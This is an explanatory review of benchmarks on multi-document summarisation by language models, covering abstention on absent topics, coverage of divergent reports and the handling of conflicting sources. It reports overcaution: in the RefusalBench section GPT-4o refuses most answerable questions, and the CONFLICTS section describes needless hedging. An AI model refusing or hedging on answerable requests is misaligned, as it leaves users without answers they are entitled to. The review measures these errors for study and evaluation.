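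When the documents did not cover the requested topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79.35% of cases, a figure that comes from conversations. GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases, but the paper does not state whether these were news or conversations. Llama 3.1 70B abstained most often, in 71.08% of news cases, and wrote a summary in the other 29%. These figures are not a fair ranking, because they are the worst results for the two GPT models and the best result for Llama.

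Models abstained less as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations. Llama 3.1 70B changed least, with a drop of under 8%. More documents give a model more near-topic material to mistake for an answer. They also make it more likely that some document does touch on the subtopic, because a model that writes 750 words around a few planted facts adds other details. In that case a short summary would not be wrong. A manual check of ordinary summaries suggests that important unplanned content is uncommon, but Belem and colleagues do not report a separate check for the absent topics.

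The test also counts any summary as a failure, whether the model invented advice about stress or listed true statements about timetables under the wrong heading. The paper's analysis of ordinary requests suggests that the second error is more common.

### Mostly irrelevant, rarely invented

When the documents did cover the subtopic, average hallucination rates ranged from 20 to 45% for news and from 52 to 75% for conversations. These rates can include true points, because any point that matches no expected insight counts as hallucinated.

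To find out what these points were, two of the paper's authors read more than 700 points from summaries of two documents. They sorted the errors into four types:

- Pedantic points are true but add nothing, such as a restatement of the subtopic or a closing "takeaway".
- Instruction errors are off the subtopic or repeat another point. When the prompt asked only for information that several documents shared, points found in a single document also counted.
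- Context errors distort a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim.
- Fabrications contradict the documents or have no support in them.

GPT-4o made 55 errors on ordinary requests about news. Of these, 62% were pedantic, 53% were instruction errors, 22% were context errors and none were fabrications, with some errors counted under more than one type. Fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors on news, so the hallucination rate mostly measures padding and irrelevance. When the documents don't cover the requested topic, though, irrelevance is enough to mislead, because a true statement about timetables under the heading "managing stress" implies that the students discussed stress.

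Belem and colleagues also tried to correct the summaries after they were generated. The introduction mentions five methods, but the results cover four: keeping only the first five points, removing points unrelated to the subtopic, removing points that merely restate it, and removing repeats. None changed the F1 score by more than 3 percentage points. Keeping the first five points worked best, since later points were more often wrong. For GPT-4o's news summaries, it lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 percentage points and recall by 4.7. A strict version of the filter for unrelated points lowered recall by 8.6 percentage points and the hallucination rate by only 1.9.

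These figures are for topics that the documents covered. Cutting a summary to five points would not help with a topic they did not cover, because the system should not write a summary in that case. The relevance filter might help, since removing every point amounts to abstaining. But its effect on recall suggests that it would sometimes delete good summaries too.

### Missed and needless refusals

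A model that answered every request with "No insights found" would get a perfect score on the absent-topic test. Belem and colleagues do not report how often the models gave this reply when the documents did cover the subtopic. Their recall scores limit how often this could have happened, because an empty summary has a recall of zero. When the prompt asked for shared information, GPT-4o's average recall ranged from 67.3% to 86.9%, so it cannot have abstained on more than about a third of those requests. That limit is too loose to be much use, so we can't tell whether Llama 3.1 70B was better at recognising absent topics or just abstained more readily.

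*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. Its tests use questions, but one version requires longer answers drawn from several passages, which is close to summarising. That version uses material from *GaRAGe* (2025), a set of 2,366 questions with more than 35,000 passages labelled for relevance. In the original GaRAGe tests, no model declined more than 31% of the questions whose passages contained nothing relevant.

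For the multi-passage version of RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues chose 100 questions that leading models had answered perfectly. They gave each question ten passages, of which up to five were relevant. Language models then altered the question or the passages to introduce one of six flaws:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for "the bat's weight", and the passages describe both an animal and a baseball bat |
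| Contradiction | One passage gives revenue of $10 million and another gives $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs a company, and the passages describe only its products |
| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, but the company has no such division |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passages give the salaries of two employees out of fifty |
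| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passages give only their dimensions |

Each flaw comes in three strengths. A low-strength flaw leaves the question answerable, so the model should answer it. If the flaw is medium or high strength, the model should refuse and give the code for that flaw. Four language models had to approve every altered case. An expert then checked a sample of 180 and passed 88.3%, so perhaps one case in eight is faulty. The finished set has 1,506 cases.

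The two error rates are:

missed refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

needless refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions

The paper's main score, refusal accuracy, is stricter than the missed refusal rate because the model must also give the right code. In the mid-2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 47.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 45.9%. GPT-4o scored 39.9% and Amazon's Nova Premier 27.9%. GPT-4o refused nearly all the unanswerable questions, but its score was low because it often gave the wrong reason.

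GPT-4o and Nova Premier made opposite errors. Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions, and these answers made up 37.6% of all its responses. It follows that about 70% of the cases were unanswerable, leaving roughly 450 answerable ones. Nova Premier attempted 357 of those and GPT-4o only 49. GPT-4o refused 92.6% of all questions, which is enough to work out the rest of this table:

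| Model | Missed refusals | Needless refusals | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 54% | about 21% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | about 6% | about 89% | 48% |
| A model that always refuses | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Judged only by missed refusals, GPT-4o looks excellent. With needless refusals included, it is barely better than a model that always refuses.

Which of the two models makes fewer errors depends on how often users ask for something that the documents do not contain. If u is the share of such requests, then:

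share of wrong decisions = u × missed refusal rate + (1 − u) × needless refusal rate

In RefusalBench, the share of requests that a model should refuse (u) is about 0.70, so GPT-4o makes the wrong decision 31% of the time and Nova Premier 44%. If u were 0.05, GPT-4o would be wrong 85% of the time and Nova Premier 23%. These figures treat a misleading summary and a needless refusal as equally bad. A developer who considers the misleading summary much worse would weight the two errors differently, but needs the rate of each to do so.

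GPT-4o summarised up to 44% of absent topics in Belem and colleagues' study, but answered only about 6% of unanswerable questions in RefusalBench. RefusalBench used a slightly later version of the model, but the prompts probably explain more of the difference. RefusalBench's prompt lists seven refusal codes and tells the model not to ignore problematic language, while the low-strength cases deliberately contain a harmless problem. GPT-4o would probably refuse needlessly much less often if given an ordinary request.

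Of the flaws RefusalBench tests, missing information is the closest to an absent topic, and models recognised it best. In the single-passage version, leading models correctly identified it in 76 to 98% of cases. They also tended to choose the code for missing information when the real problem was something else, which would raise this score.

### Results from 2026

Newer models still often fail to refuse when the documents are close to the topic. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on requests based on real queries to workplace search systems. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right subject but did not contain enough evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused most often, in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a smaller open model, refused in only 6.6%.

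Miao and colleagues do not report needless refusals either, but they measured how much of the relevant content each answer covered on 447 requests with irrelevant documents in the search results. Claude Opus 4.5 covered the most, 68.5%, so a general reluctance to answer probably does not explain its lead in refusals.

Some of the prompts included rules for handling gaps in the evidence or other problems with the documents. Only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often with such rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often. The requests also differed between prompts with and without rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. Still, an instruction such as "write 'No insights found'" may increase refusals less than a developer would hope.

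It is unclear whether reasoning before answering helps. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version. But when Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one point. The two Qwen models also differ in their training, which may account for the gain. In RefusalBench, training OLMo 2, an open model, on pairs of better and worse responses improved its refusal accuracy at every size tested.

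Models do much better when the missing item is a specific name. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on documents that software had filled in from a database. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, although several others exceeded 20%. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

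GLM-4.5 was one of several models tested in both studies. It invented answers less than 2% of the time in Roig's test at the standard setting for consistent output, but refused at most 42.7% of the evidence-gap requests in EnterpriseRAG. A model can search the text for a name and find that it isn't there, but to refuse a request about the cost of the Harrow Bridge, it has to judge whether anything in ten articles about the bridge answers the request. The absent-topic test is more like the second task, so a model that rarely invents answers about unknown names may still fail to abstain when asked to summarise an absent topic.

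Roig also found that models invented answers more often when given longer inputs. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take inputs that long invented answers more than 10% of the time. The other 24 models, including GLM-4.5, could not be tested at that length, so the best results at the two lengths come from different groups of models. But the software controlled which facts went into the documents, so a longer input could not accidentally contain the missing answer. This makes it more likely that the models in Belem and colleagues' test really did abstain less when given more documents.

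A model that summarises covered topics well may still be poor at abstaining when the documents do not cover a topic. An earlier paper using Roig's method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), reports that DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of questions about single documents in a 128,000-token input, but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist.

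Systems that run their own searches can also use up their allowed searches without recognising that a question has no answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests such systems on questions that require several searches and have no valid answer. Even the model that most often stopped correctly still usually invented an answer. Models that invented fewer answers had often run out of searches without recognising the problem, so counting only invented answers would overstate how well they detect it.

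## DiverseSumm: summarising news reports that differ

Ten news articles about one event can all be relevant and still disagree about its causes, its consequences or the number of people hurt. A summary of only what they agree on would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that the reports differ. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseSumm, a dataset for measuring how much of the differing information a summary includes. It covers 245 news events with ten articles each. Events have an average of 2.49 questions, with an average of 3.41 distinct answers per question, so a summary typically has about eight answers to cover.

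### Finding and checking the questions

Huang and colleagues began with 400 stories from Google News, mostly from March 2023, with about 40 articles each. GPT-3.5 Turbo did most of the work:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo read a few representative articles and wrote 20 questions per story, five about central facts and fifteen about opinions or predictions.
2. It read every article in full and copied out any answers to each question.
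3. A smaller language model grouped answers with the same meaning.
4. The researchers kept at most ten articles per story, favouring those with the most answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo removed nonsensical answers and questions whose answers did not differ.
5. Human annotators checked the remaining answers.

A question was valid if at least 30% of the articles contained an answer to it and those answers varied. In a trial on ten stories, only 19 of 200 questions met both conditions, up from 10 when the model had read only one article per story before writing its questions.

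The annotators accepted an answer if it addressed the question and appeared in at least one article. They were not told to check whether two answers really differed, so that judgement came from the language models. They also did not look for missing answers. On two trial stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo found only 64.6% of the answers, so a summary could report a real difference between the articles and get no credit for it.

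### One event, from articles to score

One of the events is a series of cuts to insulin prices in the United States. A question asks what insulin prices mean for the healthcare system as a whole, and the articles give four answers:

- Companies may not go on putting people before profits.
- A legal cap on the price would bring financial relief to millions and save lives.
- Policies could make diabetes treatment more affordable.
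- Patients on fixed incomes, and others less able to pay, can suffer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary first reports that three manufacturers cut their prices by 70 to 78%. It attributes the cuts to a law that caps the price at $35 a month for Medicare patients. It adds that critics say the cuts cover only part of the market and people without insurance may still struggle to pay.

Human annotators score such a summary in two ways:

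faithfulness = sentences that at least one article supports ÷ all sentences

coverage = reference answers found in the summary ÷ all reference answers

If the articles support all four sentences in the passage, its faithfulness is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00. The remark about people without insurance roughly matches the fourth answer, and the other three answers are missing, so its coverage is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. A more lenient annotator might count the $35 cap as a policy that makes treatment more affordable, which would raise coverage to 0.50. Borderline cases like this may explain why the annotators' agreement on coverage was only moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

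### Omitting a report and missing a contradiction

The four insulin answers could all be true, so a model that leaves out three of them has not overlooked a contradiction. Other questions in DiverseSumm do have conflicting answers, but the coverage score treats both kinds of question alike.

Suppose that nine articles say the Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 and one gives 2021. Four possible summaries would score as follows:

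| Summary | Coverage | Does the reader learn of the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 2019. | 0.50 | No |
| The bridge opened in 2021. | 0.50 | No |
| The bridge opened in 2019. It has carried traffic since its opening in 2021. | 1.00 | Not explicitly |
| Nine articles say that the bridge opened in 2019, but one gives 2021. | 1.00 | Yes |

Coverage can therefore show that a summary omitted a minority report, but not whether the model detected a contradiction. A model that compared the two dates and chose 2019 without mentioning the conflict scores 0.50, the same as one that overlooked the second date. The third summary gets the full score even though it contradicts itself.

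Measuring faithfulness does not solve this problem, because a summary counts as faithful if just one article supports it. The second summary is therefore fully faithful, even though nine articles disagree with it. Taken literally, the rule would even penalise the fourth summary, because no single article reports both dates.

The average score also hides whether a model reports disagreements. If every question has two answers, a model that gives both answers to half of the questions and none to the rest scores 0.50. A model that gives one answer to every question gets the same score, though it never shows the reader a disagreement. ConflictScore, a later measure, counts such one-sided claims directly.

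### The 2023 results

Huang and colleagues told the models to cover only the diverse and conflicting information, to explain how the sources differed and not to worry about length. The low coverage is therefore not a result of failing to ask. Newer models have long since replaced all four of these, so the scores are a historical baseline:

| Model | What it summarised | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
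| GPT-4 | Sentences extracted from each article | 95.63% | 36.58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full articles | 98.44% | 35.66% |
| LongChat-7B | Full articles | 92.49% | 30.04% |
| Vicuna-7B | Sentences extracted from each article | 78.42% | 13.36% |

GPT-4 covered about three of the eight answers for a typical event. However, the version tested could not take ten articles at once, so it first picked out the most important sentences from each article (five according to the paper's text, ten according to its printed prompt). Any answer outside those sentences was lost before GPT-4 wrote its summary. GPT-4 still covered rare answers better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so the extraction step cannot have removed them all.

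Answers that appeared in more articles were more likely to be included in the summary. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well each summary matched each article separately. Summaries by the more faithful models matched the first and last articles better than those in the middle.

GPT-4 was not a reliable judge of these summaries. When it compared pairs of summaries for coverage in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 60.10% of the time. It chose whichever summary came second in 17.55% of cases and whichever came first in 1.63%. Its scores for individual summaries were also unreliable. Huang and colleagues repeated the full text of some summaries, which should leave coverage unchanged, but GPT-4 scored the original higher in 53.46% of cases and the doubled version higher in 16.33%. Even the best method for judging coverage, which had GPT-4 rate a summary on a scale given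 all the questions and answers, had a correlation of only 0.37 with human judgements.

### Choosing key points before writing

A model that summarises ten articles in one step has to choose the content and the wording together. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A language model first breaks each article into short key points. A statistical method called a determinantal point process then selects a varied subset, and the language model turns that subset into a summary.

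The method starts from a table L of similarities between key points. The probability of selecting a set S is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that concerns S:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

For two points with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.75 when s is 0.50 and about 0.10 when s is 0.95. The method is nearly eight times as likely to select the less similar pair, which helps it avoid repetition.

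Padmakumar and colleagues tested this on DiverseSumm with four models. Their coverage score is the share of questions that an LLM judge, GPT-4o, could answer correctly from the summary:

| Model | Articles in one prompt | All key points | Key points chosen by GPT-4o | Key points chosen by the statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
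| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Selecting key points helped every model, though GPT-4o gained little. It also made coverage more even across the ten articles. With a single prompt, GPT-4o had favoured the first articles and Llama the last ones. Only Claude's summaries became significantly longer, so extra length does not explain the other models' gains.

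These scores are not comparable with the 2023 ones, because Padmakumar and colleagues count a question as covered even if the summary gives one article's answer and omits the answers that differ. The selection method could even make conflicts harder to see. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which barely distinguishes "opened in 2019" from "opened in 2021", so the method would tend to treat the second date as a repetition and drop it.

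### Newer models on the same articles

Liu and colleagues included DiverseSumm in their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries. They instructed five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to present both versions, with attribution, when sources conflicted on an important fact. For 24 of the events, they also paid people to write new summaries under the same instructions and without AI tools. On a five-point scale, human raters scored these summaries above the models' average by 0.44 points for informativeness and 0.38 points for faithfulness.

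The study's main comparison used human summaries said to come from the original dataset. This is puzzling, because Huang and colleagues describe their references as questions and answers, not written summaries. The newly written summaries avoid this problem. But a general rating for informativeness does not measure how many of the differing answers a summary includes, so we cannot tell from it how far the newer models have improved on GPT-4's 36.58%.

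*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether summaries disclose conflicts. Two annotators went through all 245 events and marked cases where two articles gave mutually exclusive values for the same detail. A summary "surfaces" such a conflict if it states both values and attributes each to an article that gives it.

Guan's system, CAMS, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to break each article into single claims, each with a word-for-word quotation that the software can locate in the source. The system groups claims that mean the same thing. A smaller model then checks pairs of similar claims that were not grouped together, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", for contradictions. If it finds one, the system's policy is to include both sides. Every sentence in the summary has markers that refer back to the quotations.

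| System | Differing facts covered | Conflicts surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 58% | 61% |
| Attribute First, then Generate, which selects passages before writing | 47% | 22% |
| One prompt asking for a summary with citations | – | 18% |

The first two rows show that coverage is a poor measure of whether a summary discloses conflicts. CAMS covers 11 percentage points more of the differing facts than the passage-based system, but discloses nearly three times as many conflicts. According to Guan, the single-prompt summaries typically reported one agreed value.

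All three systems used the same language model, so a stronger model cannot explain the difference, but the instructions might explain at least part of it. CAMS has an explicit policy of including both sides, while the single prompt, as Guan describes it, asked only for a summary with citations. A fairer control would tell the single-prompt model to report disagreements too. The 18% is still a useful estimate of how often a recent model discloses a conflict when its prompt focuses on something else.

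Guan separately reports that CAMS attributed each side to its source with 73% accuracy. The definition of a surfaced conflict already requires correct attribution, so this figure is hard to reconcile with it unless the figure also includes conflicts that the summaries mentioned but misattributed. On shorter sets of news articles, CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single prompt.

### False consensus in opinions and history

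A summary creates a false consensus when its sources disagree but it presents one view as shared. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using about 94 short critics' reviews for each of 914 films. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for "contrast preservation", meaning how explicitly they represented disagreements between reviewers.

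They compared a prompt containing all the reviews with a method that combines opinions before writing. For each review, a language model records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. The software then looks for the set of verdicts that differs least from the reviews overall, and a language model turns those verdicts into a summary.

| Model | Contrast score, all reviews in the prompt | Contrast score, opinions combined first |
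|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that combining opinions first makes summaries more reliable across models. Both Llama models improved greatly, although part of their gain came from writing a summary at all. When given all the reviews for one film, they had written instructions for code instead.

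GPT-5's lower score may reflect a weakness in the method. Suppose 60 critics praise a film's plot and 34 criticise it. A positive verdict disagrees with 34 reviews and a negative one with 60, so the software chooses positive. If it simply adds up the disagreements, as the paper's description suggests, it will choose the majority view on every aspect, and only a tie will produce a mixed verdict. The writing model receives no information about the 34 critics who disliked the plot. It can still write that the film has strong performances but a weak script, and the judge may have given some credit for this even though it contrasts aspects of the film, not critics' opinions.

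A change of prompt can help when the model already knows where the sources conflict. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, compared Romanian and Turkish accounts of a night attack in 1462 by Vlad the Impaler on the army of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They extracted claims from the two Wikipedia articles, used a language model to pair up the conflicting ones, and tried four prompts for summarising them. An LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 1:

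| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often chose one side's version, for instance on whether the attack succeeded. The last prompt's perfect score is less impressive because the prompt asks the model to represent and attribute the conflict, which is how Creanga and colleagues define neutrality. The historian prompt did almost as well without mentioning conflict. But the test covers only one event, and because an earlier step had already found the contradictions, it measures whether the model discloses them rather than whether it can detect them.

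Retrieval can also create a false consensus before the model writes anything. Creanga and colleagues compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on another battle, at Posada in 1330, and found that they shared only two of 119 citations. About 91% of the citations in the Romanian article supported the Romanian account. If a search returned only documents from the Romanian tradition, a model could summarise them all accurately without showing that the account is disputed.

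If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a good summary would report both figures, because an average would misrepresent both sources. But Creanga and colleagues warn of false balance when one account is demonstrably wrong. In that case, a prompt that always gives both sides equal weight would mislead the reader.

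## CONFLICTS: a different correct response for each kind of disagreement

To avoid false balance, a summariser has to work out why its sources disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct response for each kind of disagreement and tests whether models give it. The benchmark, CONFLICTS, comes from Google and has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 real search results each. Expert annotators put every query into one of five categories.

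The models answer a query from search results rather than summarise a set of documents. A good response may be a single sentence if the query has one correct answer, but if the query is contested, it is a short neutral summary of the positions in the search results.

### The five categories

| Category | Queries | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? One source gives 10 April 1912 and another gives April 1912. | Answer directly, without raising doubts or alternatives |
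| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? One source says that bus lanes might make the bus faster, and another that driving is twice as fast in the US. | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? One source reports benefits in small studies, and another advises against it. | Describe the disagreement and summarise each view neutrally |
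| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? The sources give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One source gives the date of the first episode, and another wrongly gives that of the last. | Ignore the wrong source and give the correct answer |

Annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. The transport query is complementary because buses with their own lanes can be faster than driving in one city and slower in another.

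The two opening years for the Harrow Bridge could belong in any of the last four categories. If there are two bridges with that name, the years are complementary. If 2021 comes from an old planning forecast, it is outdated, and if it is a typo, it is misinformation. Historians might also disagree about whether a partial opening in 2019 counts. LogicSumm would require the same conflict warning in all these cases, whereas CONFLICTS requires a different response in each.

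Some of these distinctions are disputable. The prompt that explains the categories to models illustrates misinformation with a source that names Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. Many governments do not recognise Jerusalem as the capital, so another annotator might have called that question contested.

Cattan and colleagues count 297 of the queries (65%) as conflicting, but that count includes queries with complementary information. Only 182 queries (40%) have answers that cannot all be true.

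### Collecting and labelling the queries

The queries come from five existing collections that the researchers chose because they tend to produce disagreements. The proportions in the table therefore do not show how common each kind of disagreement is in ordinary searches.

Short search snippets can make sources appear to conflict when they don't. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. Cattan and colleagues therefore downloaded the full pages and used an embedding model to find the most relevant 512-token passage in each. The models received each passage with its page's title, URL, snippet and, where available, publication date.

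Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently, then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. To save time, they could read answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from each search result separately. The researchers removed 18 queries with no relevant search results, so CONFLICTS does not test abstention.

Cattan and colleagues suggest that there are only five cases of misinformation because search engines demote unreliable pages, which makes it rare among the top ten results. This is plausible for web search, but the choice of queries probably also contributed, since most of the collections focus on changing facts, vague questions or controversies. A search of a company's own files has no comparable filter, so a summariser used there could encounter false documents more often than Cattan and colleagues did.

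### Three scores for one response

CONFLICTS scores each response in three ways:

grounding = sentences that the search results support ÷ sentences that state facts

answer recall = responses that include the correct answer ÷ queries with a single correct answer

expected behaviour = responses of the required kind ÷ all responses

Answer recall applies to the 228 queries in the no-conflict, outdated and misinformation categories.

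One response to the *Prison Break* query shows why the third score is needed. It gives 4 April 2017 as the premiere and 30 May 2017 as the release date, with a citation for each. Grounding and answer recall are perfect because both sentences have a source and the correct date is included. But the response fails on expected behaviour because it reconciles the wrong date with the right one. DiverseSumm's coverage score would have rewarded it for including both.

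Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each response is of the required kind. It receives the query, a description of the category and the required response, a few good and bad examples, and the response to be judged. In a check of 100 cases, it agreed with human judgements 89% of the time.

The judge does not receive the search results, so it can detect that a response describes a debate, but not whether the response omits a position in the sources. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

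### Naming the disagreement and responding to it

In the first test, models only had to name the category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3% correct, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, with 53.1%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

In the second test, models wrote answers under four conditions. The ordinary prompt asked for a "high-quality and concise answer" with citations and did not mention conflicts. Another prompt described all the categories and asked the model to choose one and answer in the same reply. In the two-step method, the model first predicted the category, and a second prompt then included a description of that category. The last condition was the same, but with the annotators' category in place of the model's prediction. These are the percentages of responses that showed the expected behaviour:

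| Model | Ordinary prompt | Category and answer in one reply | Category predicted first | True category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 76.2 | 71.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 69.9 | 75.1 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 68.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 89.3 |

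Supplying the true category raised the score by an average of 24 percentage points, and having the model predict it first raised the score by 9. Cattan and colleagues conclude that models can generally write the right kind of response, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in recognising which kind is needed. But labelling a topic as contested in the prompt practically instructs the model to describe a debate, so part of the gain may come from following instructions.

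Answer recall stayed between 86% and 94% across all models and prompts, and grounding stayed between 88% and 99%. A test that measured only these two scores would have missed most of the improvement.

### Missed conflicts and needless hedging

The average does not distinguish between two opposite errors. A model can miss a conflict and present one view of a contested question as settled. It can also hedge needlessly, expressing doubt or listing alternatives when the sources agree or when one of them is out of date. Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and found both errors. In one example of needless hedging, the model answered a query about visitors to the International Space Station by giving a total of 258 people as of May 2022 and adding that other sources put the figure above 260. A better response would give the latest total, 279, and label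 the earlier figures as out of date.

The table shows the percentage of this model's responses that had the expected behaviour in each category:

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Category predicted first | True category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

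With the ordinary prompt, the model handled only about a third of the 115 contested questions correctly. Predicting the category first doubled that share, adding about 43 correct responses. It also led to about six fewer correct responses among the 161 queries without a conflict. This loss is small enough to be chance, although it was twice as large when the model chose the category and answered in one reply.

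If the model wrongly predicts a clash of opinions when the sources agree, the second prompt leads it to hedge needlessly by presenting a debate that the sources do not contain. Both kinds of error became less common when the category was correct.

Whether the two-step method is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. Ignoring the small gain on outdated information and misinformation, the change in the overall score, in percentage points, is:

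change = 37.1 × share of contested queries − 3.7 × share of queries without a conflict

In CONFLICTS, 25% of queries are contested and 35% have no conflict, so the change is 9.3 − 1.3 = 8.0. If only 5% were contested and 90% had no conflict, the change would be 1.9 − 3.3, a loss of about 1.5. The method breaks even when queries without a conflict are ten times as common as contested ones. This calculation treats both errors as equally serious, although missing a disagreement about a medical treatment matters far more than adding a needless caveat about opening hours.

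Reporting the two errors separately would let developers weight them to suit their users. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) does this for questions with several answers. A language model lists the answers in a response and identifies the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. The scores are:

conflict recall = real conflicts that the response reports ÷ all real conflicts in the passages

conflict precision = reported conflicts that are real ÷ all reported conflicts

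Suppose the passages disagree about when the Harrow Bridge opened and who designed it. A response reports the first disagreement, leaves out the second, and wrongly presents "2019" and "May 2019" as conflicting dates. Its recall is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 because it reported one of the two real conflicts, and its precision is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 because one of the two conflicts it reported is real.

### Repeating the test in 2026

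A repeat of the experiment found far fewer missed conflicts. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, used the original prompts on 406 of the queries and set aside the rest for choosing settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash again wrote the answers and judged them, and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged them a second time. The table compares the percentage of responses with the expected behaviour:

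| Category in the prompt | Original study | Repeat, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeat, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| True category | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

The true category helped in every case, but by 6 to 7 percentage points in the repeat, compared with 22 in the original study. Predicted categories helped according to the first judge but made no significant difference according to the second. On contested questions, the ordinary prompt scored 82.4% with the first judge, whereas the original study gives 36.2% for the thinking version of the same model and reports similar trends for the others.

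Khatri and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a more lenient judge. Although the judging model had the same name, its instructions contained fewer examples, and Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Scoring one saved set of answers with both judges would show how much of the difference comes from the judging.

Agreement with human annotators does not show which judge is better. The judge in the repeat agreed with them on 92 of 100 answers, slightly more than the 89 in the original study. But about 90% of those answers had the expected behaviour, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. Corrected for chance, agreement in the repeat is only 0.46, and the original study does not report a corrected figure.

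Scoring whether a model names the right category of disagreement does not depend on a judge, and results on this task improved somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% in the repeat, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Flash model available to the researchers in October 2026, scored 70.0%. Its score fell to 66.7% when it was given more thinking time.

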